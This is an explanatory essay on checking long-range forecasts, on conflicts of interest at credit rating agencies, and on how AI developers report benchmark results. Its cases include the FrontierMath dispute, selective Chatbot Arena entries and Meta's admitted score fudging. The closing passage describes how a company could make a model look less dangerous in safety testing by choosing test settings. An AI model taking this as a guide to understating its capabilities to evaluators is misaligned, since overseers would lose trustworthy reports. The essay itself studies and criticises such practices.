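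Answers to unsettled questions can also depend on how the question is worded, and paying people for agreement would not fix this. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its tournament results, a reader pointed out that members of the public had given estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, though he expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. People who all saw the same wording could agree closely even if the wording had produced their answers.

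### Letting a panel decide

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel settles some of its questions by polling its own members. In one question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and predict what percentage of the panel will say, in December 2030, that each description best matches reality. In the rapid description, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Polling the panel gives a vague question a definite answer on a fixed date. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid description and 28% the slow one.

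In its first report, the institute presented these figures as probabilities and said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025 readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of being elected. Similarly, a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate might answer 23% because she expects that share of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another might give the same answer because she sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist would recognise it, and no chance that anyone would call it rapid otherwise. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the report to describe the figures as predicted votes.

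This was an honest error, and readers could catch it because the institute had published the exact question. The original figure was still misleading, since a legislator would naturally read "23% chance" as a statement about AI, not about a future poll. Such questions also let the forecasters determine the result. New panel members or a trend in opinion among the panel could shift the answer even if nothing about AI had changed.

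### Nearer events as substitutes

The remaining option is to score forecasts of earlier events that should happen if a long-run prediction is right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest asking experts for early-warning signs that are closely linked to the distant outcome but not to one another, so that each adds information. In 2015, experts chose three such signs for the prediction that AI will severely disrupt office work by 2040. Karger and his colleagues also propose pairing every distant question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback immediately. They would trust the reciprocal scores only where these had proved useful in other ways, such as predicting events that can be checked.

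A wager can use a nearer or milder event in the same way. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, expects AI to transform the world economy but doesn't know whether the change will be good or bad. His bet with Caplan therefore pays him $5,000 if either kind of drastic change has happened by the end of 2044. He could collect after an economic collapse but not after human extinction.

These substitutes help settle an argument only if the two sides expect different things in the near future. Suppose people who fear an AI catastrophe give each warning sign in a series a 60% chance of appearing, and sceptics give each 50%. If the first group is right, it would take about 150 independent signs on average before the record favoured them by 20 to 1. A handful of signs would barely change the odds, and signs that all depend on the same advance in AI are not independent.

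In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI disagreed sharply about extinction but largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Scoring those indicators could therefore do little to show which group was right, and neither did the questions that had resolved by 2025. Participants who best predicted the others' views gave lower estimates of every extinction risk, but this shows only that people who understood the group's opinions were less worried than the rest. The institute plans to compare accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would directly test whether good short-range forecasters are also good long-range ones. Until the later questions resolve, nobody can say how much someone's success at forecasting next year's AI models should increase trust in their estimate of extinction risk.

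## Did reputation keep credit rating agencies honest?

Credit rating agencies have published long-range forecasts for more than a century, and unlike forecasts of human extinction, theirs can eventually be checked. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a company, a government or a particular bond is to repay what it owes. An agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures, so a bad rating can go unnoticed for a long time. But the agencies rate tens of thousands of securities, and some default while the agencies still need customers. The agencies have long argued that this need keeps them honest.

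### A grade that the seller pays for

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) each have about 40% of the credit rating business, and Fitch has about 15%. Their grades run in steps called notches from AAA down to D, which is for bonds in default. Bonds rated BBB− or better count as investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or "junk". Moody's uses slightly different labels, so its Baa is the same as S&P's BBB.

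A credit rating doesn't give a probability of default. S&P describes a AAA borrower's capacity to repay as "extremely strong" and a AA borrower's as "very strong", phrases much like those that Sherman Kent's colleagues interpreted so differently. Ratings can still be checked by whether lower-rated bonds default more often, and over long periods they do. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) cites a study of the years 1900 to 1943 in which 10% of Moody's top-rated debt defaulted, compared with more than 40% of debt rated Ba, just below investment grade.

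In 1909 John Moody published the first ratings, which covered railroad bonds, in a book he sold to investors. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuer, the company or government selling the bond. Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain in *Credit Rating Industry* that this was partly because fast photocopiers let investors copy the ratings without buying the book. Under the issuer-pays arrangement, a company borrowing $200 million for ten years typically pays $80,000 to $100,000 for a rating, which the agency then publishes for free.

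The buyers of a bond want an accurate rating, but the issuer, who is the agency's customer, wants a high one because it lets the issuer borrow more cheaply. The agencies answer that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped believing them. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) collects several versions of this defence. A Moody's executive said in 1995 that the firm's track record was "our bread and butter". According to a share analyst, S&P was still saying in June 2007 that reputation mattered more to it than revenue.

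Partnoy doubted that reputation explained the agencies' success, because they had prospered since the mid-1970s even as their ratings became less informative. He attributed their success to regulation. American bank regulators had used ratings since the 1930s to limit which bonds banks could hold. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that relied on ratings from a few approved agencies, and other regulators copied it. Many banks, insurers and funds then either could not hold bonds with low ratings or had to set aside more money to hold them. An agency could therefore sell what Partnoy calls a "regulatory license", which was valuable to an issuer whether or not anybody believed the rating.

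### Earning trust and then spending it

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, test the agencies' defence with a model. Investors don't know whether an agency always reports what it finds or reports whatever earns it the most. A good record makes them more confident that it is honest, which raises the fee an issuer will pay for a high grade. An issuer that gets a low grade cancels the sale and pays nothing. An agency that cares only about profit therefore earns a fee by approving a bad bond, but risks its reputation because the bond may fail.

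Whether a rating agency profits from honesty depends on where the rest of its income comes from. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency's future business is worth $900 million from ordinary bonds and $100 million from complex ones. It could earn an extra $30 million this year by approving bad complex bonds, with a 5% chance of being caught and losing all its future business. The expected loss is $50 million, so honesty is more profitable. If the complex business grows tenfold, the future business is worth $1.9 billion and the expected loss rises to $95 million, but the extra income rises to $300 million, so approving bad bonds becomes more profitable.

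Mathis and colleagues prove that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. An agency that depends on complex products is sometimes too lax whatever its reputation, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. High grades are worth more when investors trust the agency, so the most trusted agency earns the most by selling undeserved ones.

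A good reputation can also survive some failures when defaults are rare. Say AAA bonds default 1% of the time if an agency is honest and 5% of the time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, an investor who is 95% sure that the agency is honest would still be 79% sure after one default. An investor who started at 50% would drop to 17%.

An agency may also want investors to think it is strict and issuers to think it is lenient, as Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) point out in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*. In Cole and Cooley's (2014) model, in *Rating Agencies*, reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. Cole and Cooley blame distorted ratings mainly on regulators' reliance on them. Theory alone cannot settle their disagreement with Mathis and colleagues, because each result follows from its own assumptions.

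### The mortgage ratings

The complex products were mostly mortgage securities. A bank buys thousands of home loans, pools them, and sells claims on the payments in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top one loses money only when those below it are wiped out. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is built the same way from other debts, often the lower tranches of mortgage securities.

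The ratings depend heavily on assumptions about whether loans will default together. For example, a pool might contain two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and have a top tranche that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of that is 1%, so the tranche is much safer than either loan. If the loans always default together, as they might when house prices fall, the chance is 10% and the tranche is no safer than either loan.

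With favourable assumptions, banks could turn weak loans into highly rated securities. About 60% of all such products had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds, according to Jeon and Lovo. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn say the industry's profit growth was concentrated in these products. The model of Mathis and colleagues predicts inflated ratings in this situation. They found that the share of subprime mortgage securities (those backed by loans to risky borrowers) rated AAA had risen over the previous eight years, other things being equal, though agencies that honestly believed house prices would keep rising might have produced the same trend.

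House prices then fell. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by Benmelech and Dlugosz, reports more than 2,000 downgrades of these products in November 2007 alone. Agencies cut 500 tranches by more than ten notches, and ten notches are enough to take a bond from AAA to junk. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 affected securities that had been rated AAA.

The downgrades show that the ratings were badly wrong, but not that anyone lied. Calomiris, an economist at Columbia University, thinks the errors were too obvious to be innocent. In *The Debasement of Ratings*, he explains that the agencies' models drew on about ten years of house prices, a period with only one recession, in 2001, when prices unusually kept rising. The models also treated borrowers who gave no proof of income as nearly as safe as borrowers with the same credit score who did, although the mortgage company Freddie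 Mac had called loans without proof of income "dangerous" in 1990 and stopped dealing in them.

However, Merrill Lynch, UBS and Citibank kept issuing subprime securities in 2006 and 2007, when the warning signs were public, and Merrill had to sell itself in a hurry in 2008. Firms with a lot to lose evidently made the same mistake as the rating agencies, or ignored the same risks.

Calomiris's better evidence concerns the buyers. Moody's published figures on its ratings' performance up to December 2005, showing that CDO tranches rated Baa had a 20% chance of defaulting within five years, compared with 2% for corporate bonds rated Baa. Professional investors could therefore have known that these CDO tranches were ten times as likely to default, yet CDO sales roughly doubled the next year. Calomiris argues that fund managers wanted inflated ratings because they could then buy riskier bonds that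 paid more while satisfying regulators and looking prudent to their clients.

If he is right, the agencies' defence fails even without secret dishonesty. Reputation restrains a firm only if its audience punishes inaccuracy, and part of the agencies' audience gained from inaccurate ratings. The savers whose money the managers were investing often bore the losses, and few of them would have read Moody's figures.

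### Ordinary companies' debt

The agencies have said that the inaccurate ratings were confined to these products, which were unusually complex. Corporate bonds are simpler, and anyone can read the accounts of a listed company. Becker and Milbourn studied corporate bond ratings during the rise of Fitch, which was a small firm until the 1990s. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Legislators had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings.

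Fitch's market share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate it rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s, but in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed in industries where competition rose a lot and in those where it rose a little.

The ratings got worse where Fitch gained market share. Moody's and S&P moved their grades closer to AAA, and the grades explained less of the difference in interest rates between bonds and became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

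Financial ratios from company accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch gained ground as elsewhere, so the ratings themselves seem to have been the problem, not the difficulty of predicting default there. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. Staying honest costs an agency money now but protects its future profits, so an agency that expects smaller profits later has less reason to do it.

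Jeon and Lovo describe contrary evidence from the market for rating insurance companies. When S&P entered this market, which A.M. Best had previously controlled, it applied stricter standards than Best did. A newcomer that has to win investors' trust may behave differently from an established agency that is losing customers.

*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, by Herpfer and Maturana, measures the conflict of interest more directly, using loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. On a $2.25 billion loan to Disney in 2005, for example, the interest rate would stay the same if S&P cut Disney's rating from A+ to A, but a cut from A to A− would raise it by 0.01 percentage points, costing Disney up to $225,000 a year. An agency that rated only the risk of default would ignore this difference in cost.

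Rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost it more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the likelihood of a downgrade fell by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or 26% of the average rate. The agencies were also slower to make the downgrades they did make when the cost was higher. The effect was stronger for their more profitable clients. Herpfer and Maturana compare the same borrower and the same loan at different times, so safer companies choosing different contracts probably doesn't explain the results. Borrowers hiding bad news is also an unlikely explanation, since the pattern held when commodity prices crashed and everyone could see which companies were in trouble.

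Banks that made these loans seem to have known about the leniency, because they charged an interest margin about 6% higher for each standard deviation of extra downgrade cost. They also sold such loans more often and sooner than other loans. The funds and other investors who bought them seem to have been less careful. A year after a bank made such a loan, its extra yield had shrunk significantly, and it stayed lower for the rest of the loan's life. So the leniency again hurt the people least able to check.

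### Ratings that investors pay for

If the issuer's money is the problem, ratings should improve when investors pay instead, as they do at a few agencies, including Egan-Jones and Rapid Ratings. *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023) cites a study which found that Rapid Ratings downgraded bonds nearing default before Moody's did, early enough to save investors a good deal of money.

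Investors seem to treat the two kinds of agency differently. Nguyen and colleagues followed the shareholdings of American funds and institutions from 1999 to 2017. The institutions sold shares around the time Egan-Jones downgraded a company, but did not react to downgrades by the three big agencies. They reacted to upgrades by the big three, but not to upgrades by Egan-Jones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that agencies paid by issuers tend to delay bad news but have no reason to hold back good news.

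Competition from an investor-paid agency also seems to improve the ratings of issuer-paid agencies. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) compares S&P's ratings of each company before and after the investor-paid Egan-Jones began to cover it, and finds that S&P's ratings responded more to changes in risk afterwards. Egan-Jones gave investors a second opinion against which they could judge S&P. Fitch's growth, which gave issuers another place to buy a rating, had the opposite effect on S&P.

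A direct comparison gives less support to the investor-paid model. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares Egan-Jones's corporate bond ratings with those of each of the big three. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones did update its ratings more often and had fewer sudden drops of several notches. These findings are a problem for studies that treat Egan-Jones as the honest benchmark, such as *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, which measures ratings inflation by the gap between S&P's ratings and Egan-Jones's.

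Investor-paid agencies also have trouble making money, because investors who haven't paid can learn a rating from a friend, or from the bond's price once subscribers have traded on it. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, shows in a model that this free-riding helps stop these agencies from taking over the market even when their ratings are more accurate. Sangiorgi and Spatt add that an investor-paid agency gains if bond prices reveal less of its information, while an issuer-paid agency can publish its ratings to everyone.

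### Evidence of care, and of incompetence

The strongest evidence that reputation restrains the agencies comes from companies in trouble. *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* (Weidner, 2022) summarises research by Sam Bonsall, Karl Muller and colleagues on 537 companies between 2003 and 2015. The researchers looked at the part of each rating that a company's financial figures could not explain, and which therefore reflected the agency's own judgement. Ratings of riskier companies were more accurate, timely and cautious, and the agencies were much less likely to have misrated companies that later went bankrupt.

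Bonsall's explanation is that mistakes about risky companies are conspicuous. If an agency rates a company AAA and it fails a year later, everyone notices, so the agency assigns its best analysts to such companies. This would mean that reputation works where failures are likely and visible. Agencies might then be strict with a company close to bankruptcy and lenient with a healthy client for whom one notch costs half a million dollars a year. But that does not fully reconcile the two studies, because Herpfer and Maturana found the reluctance to downgrade at every level of initial rating. Agencies have also been wrong in conspicuous cases. All three rated the energy company Enron investment grade until a few days before its bankruptcy in 2001, and the major agencies kept the investment bank Lehman Brothers at investment grade until the morning it failed in 2008.

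Douglas Lucas, a former analyst of mortgage securities, argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023) that the agencies were bad at their job more than corrupt. He examines the two years from July 2007 to June 2009. Banks had sold $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006 but almost none after 2007, so S&P could not win new business by being lenient. It also had a strong reason to repair its reputation, yet its ratings stayed much too high.

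In April 2008 analysts at the bank UBS listed 292 subprime bonds on which they expected investors to lose money. S&P still rated 96 of them investment grade, including 24 rated AAA. In July the analysts listed 257 bonds on which they expected investors to lose everything, and S&P rated 39 of those investment grade. Investors did lose everything on all 257. Lucas wrote the UBS reports, so he is comparing S&P's ratings with his own forecasts, but those forecasts came true. He concludes that S&P had earned good money for decades without needing to be good at judging risk, and had lost the skill.

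His evidence shows that fees for new subprime ratings were not the only cause, but it does not rule out every other motive. S&P still rated other bonds for the same banks. Steep downgrades could also force funds and insurers to sell, making the crisis worse. In 2009 Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at Moody's, alleged that the firm was knowingly keeping some ratings too high because it feared how downgrades would affect the market. Moody's denied this.

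Traders with money at stake reacted faster than S&P did. By the end of 2007, insurance against losses on the subprime bonds rated BBB− cost 71% to 81% of the insured amount up front, which implied that most of the money was already lost. Partnoy had proposed in 1999 that regulators replace ratings with a similar market measure, the extra interest that investors demand on a risky bond. Markets' record is mixed, though, because investors had also bought those $509 billion of bonds in 2006.

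### Opinions, lawsuits and the Dodd-Frank Act

An agency that misjudges a bond rarely has to compensate anyone. In the United States, ratings have counted as opinions, protected by the First Amendment as journalists' opinions are, even when the rated company paid for them. Auditors, who check companies' accounts, can be sued. Sangiorgi and Spatt explain that an auditor confirms what has already happened, which leaves little room for disagreement, while a rating is a forecast. To prove that an agency lied, an investor must therefore show that the agency didn't believe its own rating, not just that the bond defaulted.

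Prosecutors with access to internal records have a better chance. In 2013 the US Department of Justice sued S&P, alleging that concern for its market share and profits had led it to inflate ratings and defraud investors. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.5 billion, according to Lucas. That was about twice the peak annual profit of Moody's, a rival of similar size, in 2007. But the settlement came eight years after the ratings collapsed, and S&P had earned much of its income from them even earlier.

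In their separate settlements, S&P and Moody's both promised to keep business concerns out of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies were about as reluctant to impose costly downgrades in 2016 as they had been in 2001. They conclude that the settlements failed to deter the agencies, at least for this type of loan.

Congress tried to change rating agencies' incentives with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The law required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules, which Partnoy had recommended a decade earlier. Regulators have largely done so for banks, but Sangiorgi and Spatt note that the requirement did not cover state governments or foreign regulators. Many private contracts also refer to ratings, so issuers still need them. Congress also tried to make rating agencies legally liable for their ratings, an attempt that Sangiorgi and Spatt call "spectacularly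 unsuccessful".

A third part of the law required the SEC to study a system in which a public board, instead of the issuer, would choose the agency that rates a new structured product. The issuer would still pay. The SEC had to adopt such a system unless it found a better one. In 2023, Lucas still described an industry in which issuers choose and pay the agency.

*Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* (Lynch, 2009) proposes a publicly funded rating agency to give investors a second opinion. Calomiris would tie agencies' fees to how well their ratings predict defaults, which would give agencies a scored record and a direct financial reason to be accurate. However, a twenty-year bond might default long after the agency had been paid.

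Jeon and Lovo observe that the big agencies remained very powerful after the crisis damaged their reputations. If reputation had been their main asset, they should have lost more business. Their continued power fits Partnoy's view that issuers were buying something besides the agencies' reputation.

### When a good name was not enough

Payment by issuers did not distort every rating, as S&P's lead over Egan-Jones shows. The pressure to rate favorably was greatest when a client brought in a lot of money. Herpfer and Maturana cite studies which found that agencies gave more optimistic ratings to mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities from large issuers that provided more business. Nguyen and colleagues cite another study, which found that agencies gave higher ratings to companies that also bought other services from them.

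Letting the issuer choose the agency can distort ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies independently rate a bond, and each is equally likely to be one notch too high, exactly right, or one notch too low. If the issuer publishes only the highest rating, it will be two-thirds of a notch too high on average. If the errors are three notches instead of one, as they might be for a complicated product, the published rating will be two notches too high on average. Test results for an AI model would be biased in the same way if its developer could choose among several testers and publish only the most favorable result.

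Issuers of structured products could shop around for ratings. An agency charged one fee for explaining its model and indicating the likely grade, and a second fee for issuing the rating if the client wanted it. A client who disliked the likely grade could turn down the rating, and investors would never hear of it. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that some issuers did shop around. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping was not the main cause of the collapse.

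Issuers of corporate bonds find it much harder to shop for ratings. Moody's and S&P rate nearly every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, and can work from published accounts. The issuer of a mortgage product can prevent a rating by withholding information about the loans. The complexity of these products therefore gave issuers more control over who rated them, and made it harder for outsiders to tell a lenient rating from an honest mistake.

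Failures also came too rarely and too late to discipline the people responsible. For years, while house prices rose, few highly rated mortgage securities defaulted, so an inflated AAA looked the same as a deserved one. An agency might eventually lose its reputation, but its employees could take their bonuses and leave first. In December 2006 a manager who worked on CDO ratings at a major agency emailed a colleague that the agencies were creating a "monster", and hoped they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The mass downgrades began about six months later.

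## How accurate are AI companies' reports on their own models?

AI companies can grade their own products, whereas the seller of a bond has to pay somebody else to grade it. Readers seldom have another score to compare with the company's. Among the public test results in *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party.

### How a test becomes a published score

Before a launch, a company's researchers pick the benchmarks, write the model's instructions and set how much computing it may use. For tasks with many steps, they also need a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages what it remembers between steps. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that different research teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and send them to a central team, which publishes them. The results usually appear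 in a launch post for the public and a longer technical document called a system card.

The harness can matter more than any other choice the testers make. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, by up to 11%, and another model's by up to 15%. Testers also decide how to handle technical failures. OpenAI ran two of its 2025 models on only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with its test systems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would have scored about 67% on the full set if it had failed the other 23.

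Companies can also run a test at several settings and publish the best result. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 model, states in a note under its tables that scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much the model reasons before answering. Even if effort made no difference, the highest of several scores would tend to be inflated by luck.

A model's score means little without other scores to compare it with, and companies choose those too. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In eight, the developers had rerun the competing models under the same conditions as their own. In 22, they had copied at least some competitors' scores from elsewhere, so a gap between two models might come from the models or from differences in how they were tested. Only eight reports included any result from an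 outside tester.

Gaps in a comparison table can also make a company's model look better. OpenAI's post gives Astra 67.0 on an index of programming ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but leaves the entry blank for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fable 5.1 led that index with 70. OpenAI may not have had the figure in time, and the same post shows Fable 5.1 ahead on a broader index, by 65.7 to 61.2.

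### The mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. On 18 April 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

The two runs differed in at least three ways. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested the December version on a different benchmark, said every version OpenAI released used less computing power than that one. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes an OpenAI employee, Wenda Zhou, who said the company had tuned the public version for speed and everyday use. The set of problems had grown from 180 to 290. Epoch AI says in a note to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it had no part in OpenAI's tests, and that OpenAI might have used a better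 harness or more computing power.

OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that agreed with Epoch AI's later one. The 25% was therefore probably a real measurement, but of a system that customers could not buy. Most people would remember only the larger number and so overestimate the product.

OpenAI's connection with the test was a separate problem. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about it.

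According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders cannot directly check whether it kept that promise. The later result is mild evidence that it did, because a model that had learned the solutions should have scored well above 10%. But a company can gain from seeing a test without training on it, for instance by using the problems to choose which version of a model to develop further.

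### Twenty-seven entries for one place

Developers who want an independent score can enter their models in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard ranked by public votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which tracked anonymous models on the site, found that Meta entered 27 unreleased variants in a single month before it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta's total was 43 including a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google entered 10. The developers could release whichever variant they liked and leave the other scores unpublished.

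Publishing only the best of several scores is like asking several rating agencies for a grade and publishing the highest. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model on LMArena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. LMArena argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise.

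Both sides are right about that, and a developer with many entries can exploit the noise. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If a developer entered 27 identical copies and the scores were frozen at that point, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the model's true level. But LMArena keeps collecting votes after release, which pulls a lucky score back down. LMArena calculates that the advantage is about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as more votes arrive.

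Singh and colleagues put the advantage much higher, but their figures are hard to use. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 from testing 20 in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. The paper's experiment with two *different* versions of a model is more convincing. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between, although the company's own tests had rated both as candidates for release.

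A gain of that kind need not be luck, because voters may really prefer one version. LMArena thinks it is good to help developers find that version. The software developer Simon Willison replies that the arrangement encourages companies to build for the leaderboard and hides how their other versions scored. Singh and colleagues found that training a model largely on Chatbot Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test designed to resemble the leaderboard, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI model, not the public, judged that test.

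Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena also had a business interest in defending the leaderboard. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

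Meta's case went further than choosing among entries. In 2025 it denied reports that it had raised Llama 4's scores by testing a version that the public could not use. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, later said in an interview, as he left to start his own company, that "results were fudged a little bit." The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which quotes him, also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was unhappy with Meta by then, but people rarely say this about their own employer's published results. In most cases where a company's figure differs from an outsider's, the motive is unclear.

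### Company figures against outsiders' in 2026

OpenAI's launch post reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. The post's table lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, in the same row. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that owns the test, reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with the plain harness that the foundation gives every model.

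Sol's 7.8% came from the plain harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness for Astra, and any developer can use the same features. But TNW concedes that it had itself compared 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat.

The reported score also depends on the choice of effort setting. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's table for the highest effort setting. The published 99.9% comes from a lower setting and is the best score among the six settings that ARC Prize tried. The 1.3-point difference matters little here, except that 99.9% makes the test sound solved.

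Other figures changed after OpenAI published them. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post from the afternoon of 3 September with later ones. Astra's reported rate of hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's listed score on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, was 83% the next day, and has since returned to 87.8%. Some changes helped competitors, as when two Anthropic models gained nearly two points each on a medical test.

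OpenAI told Forlini that most tests vary by a few points from run to run, and that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, considered late changes normal because the model and the test settings are often still changing in the last days before a launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. The changes went in both directions, and several of those that favoured Astra did not last, so carelessness under a deadline explains them at least as well as benchmaxxing does.

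The two most thorough outside checks concern Chinese models. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on CAISI's own benchmarks it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined the Chinese company Z.ai's claim that its new model fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming ability. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best downloadable model for programming, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's own tests.

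In neither case does the gap seem to come from false scores. CAISI reran GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced both developers' figures. The table gives some of CAISI's own results, as percentages:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (public) | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA science questions (public) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
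| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (public) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive, hacking puzzles (public) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs (not public) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |

On mathematics, science and software repair, the Chinese models score within a few points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it, but on PortBench they are 16 to 18 points behind. They may have been trained on questions from well-known public tests, though both also trailed on the hacking puzzles, which are public. Another possible explanation is that easy tests, on which every good model scores above 90%, hide differences that harder ones reveal. In either case, a company can report accurate scores and still make its model look better than it is by choosing the tests.

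CAISI has its own bias to guard against, since it is an American agency ranking Chinese AI models. It committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also published findings in the Chinese models' favour, such as that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. When it tested GLM-5.2, it used the instructions that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which the model's scores were 5–10% lower.

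These gaps all favour the company, but people look hardest at scores that seem too good, and matching scores don't make news. Matches are common on simple tests such as GPQA, where Epoch AI finds that developers' scores generally agree with independent runs. In the wider collection behind *Evaluation Cards*, reported scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure, though some of those disagreements may be between organisations that didn't develop the model.

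Differences of this kind are hard to trace because companies publish so few details. *Evaluation Cards* had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers had filled in none.

### Safety reports and the temptation to understate

Test settings can make a model look more or less capable, and a company reporting on danger may prefer that its model look less capable. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but 35.2% with ARC Prize's plain harness and reasoning switched off. If the test had measured skill at making weapons, a company could have published the lower score without saying anything false.

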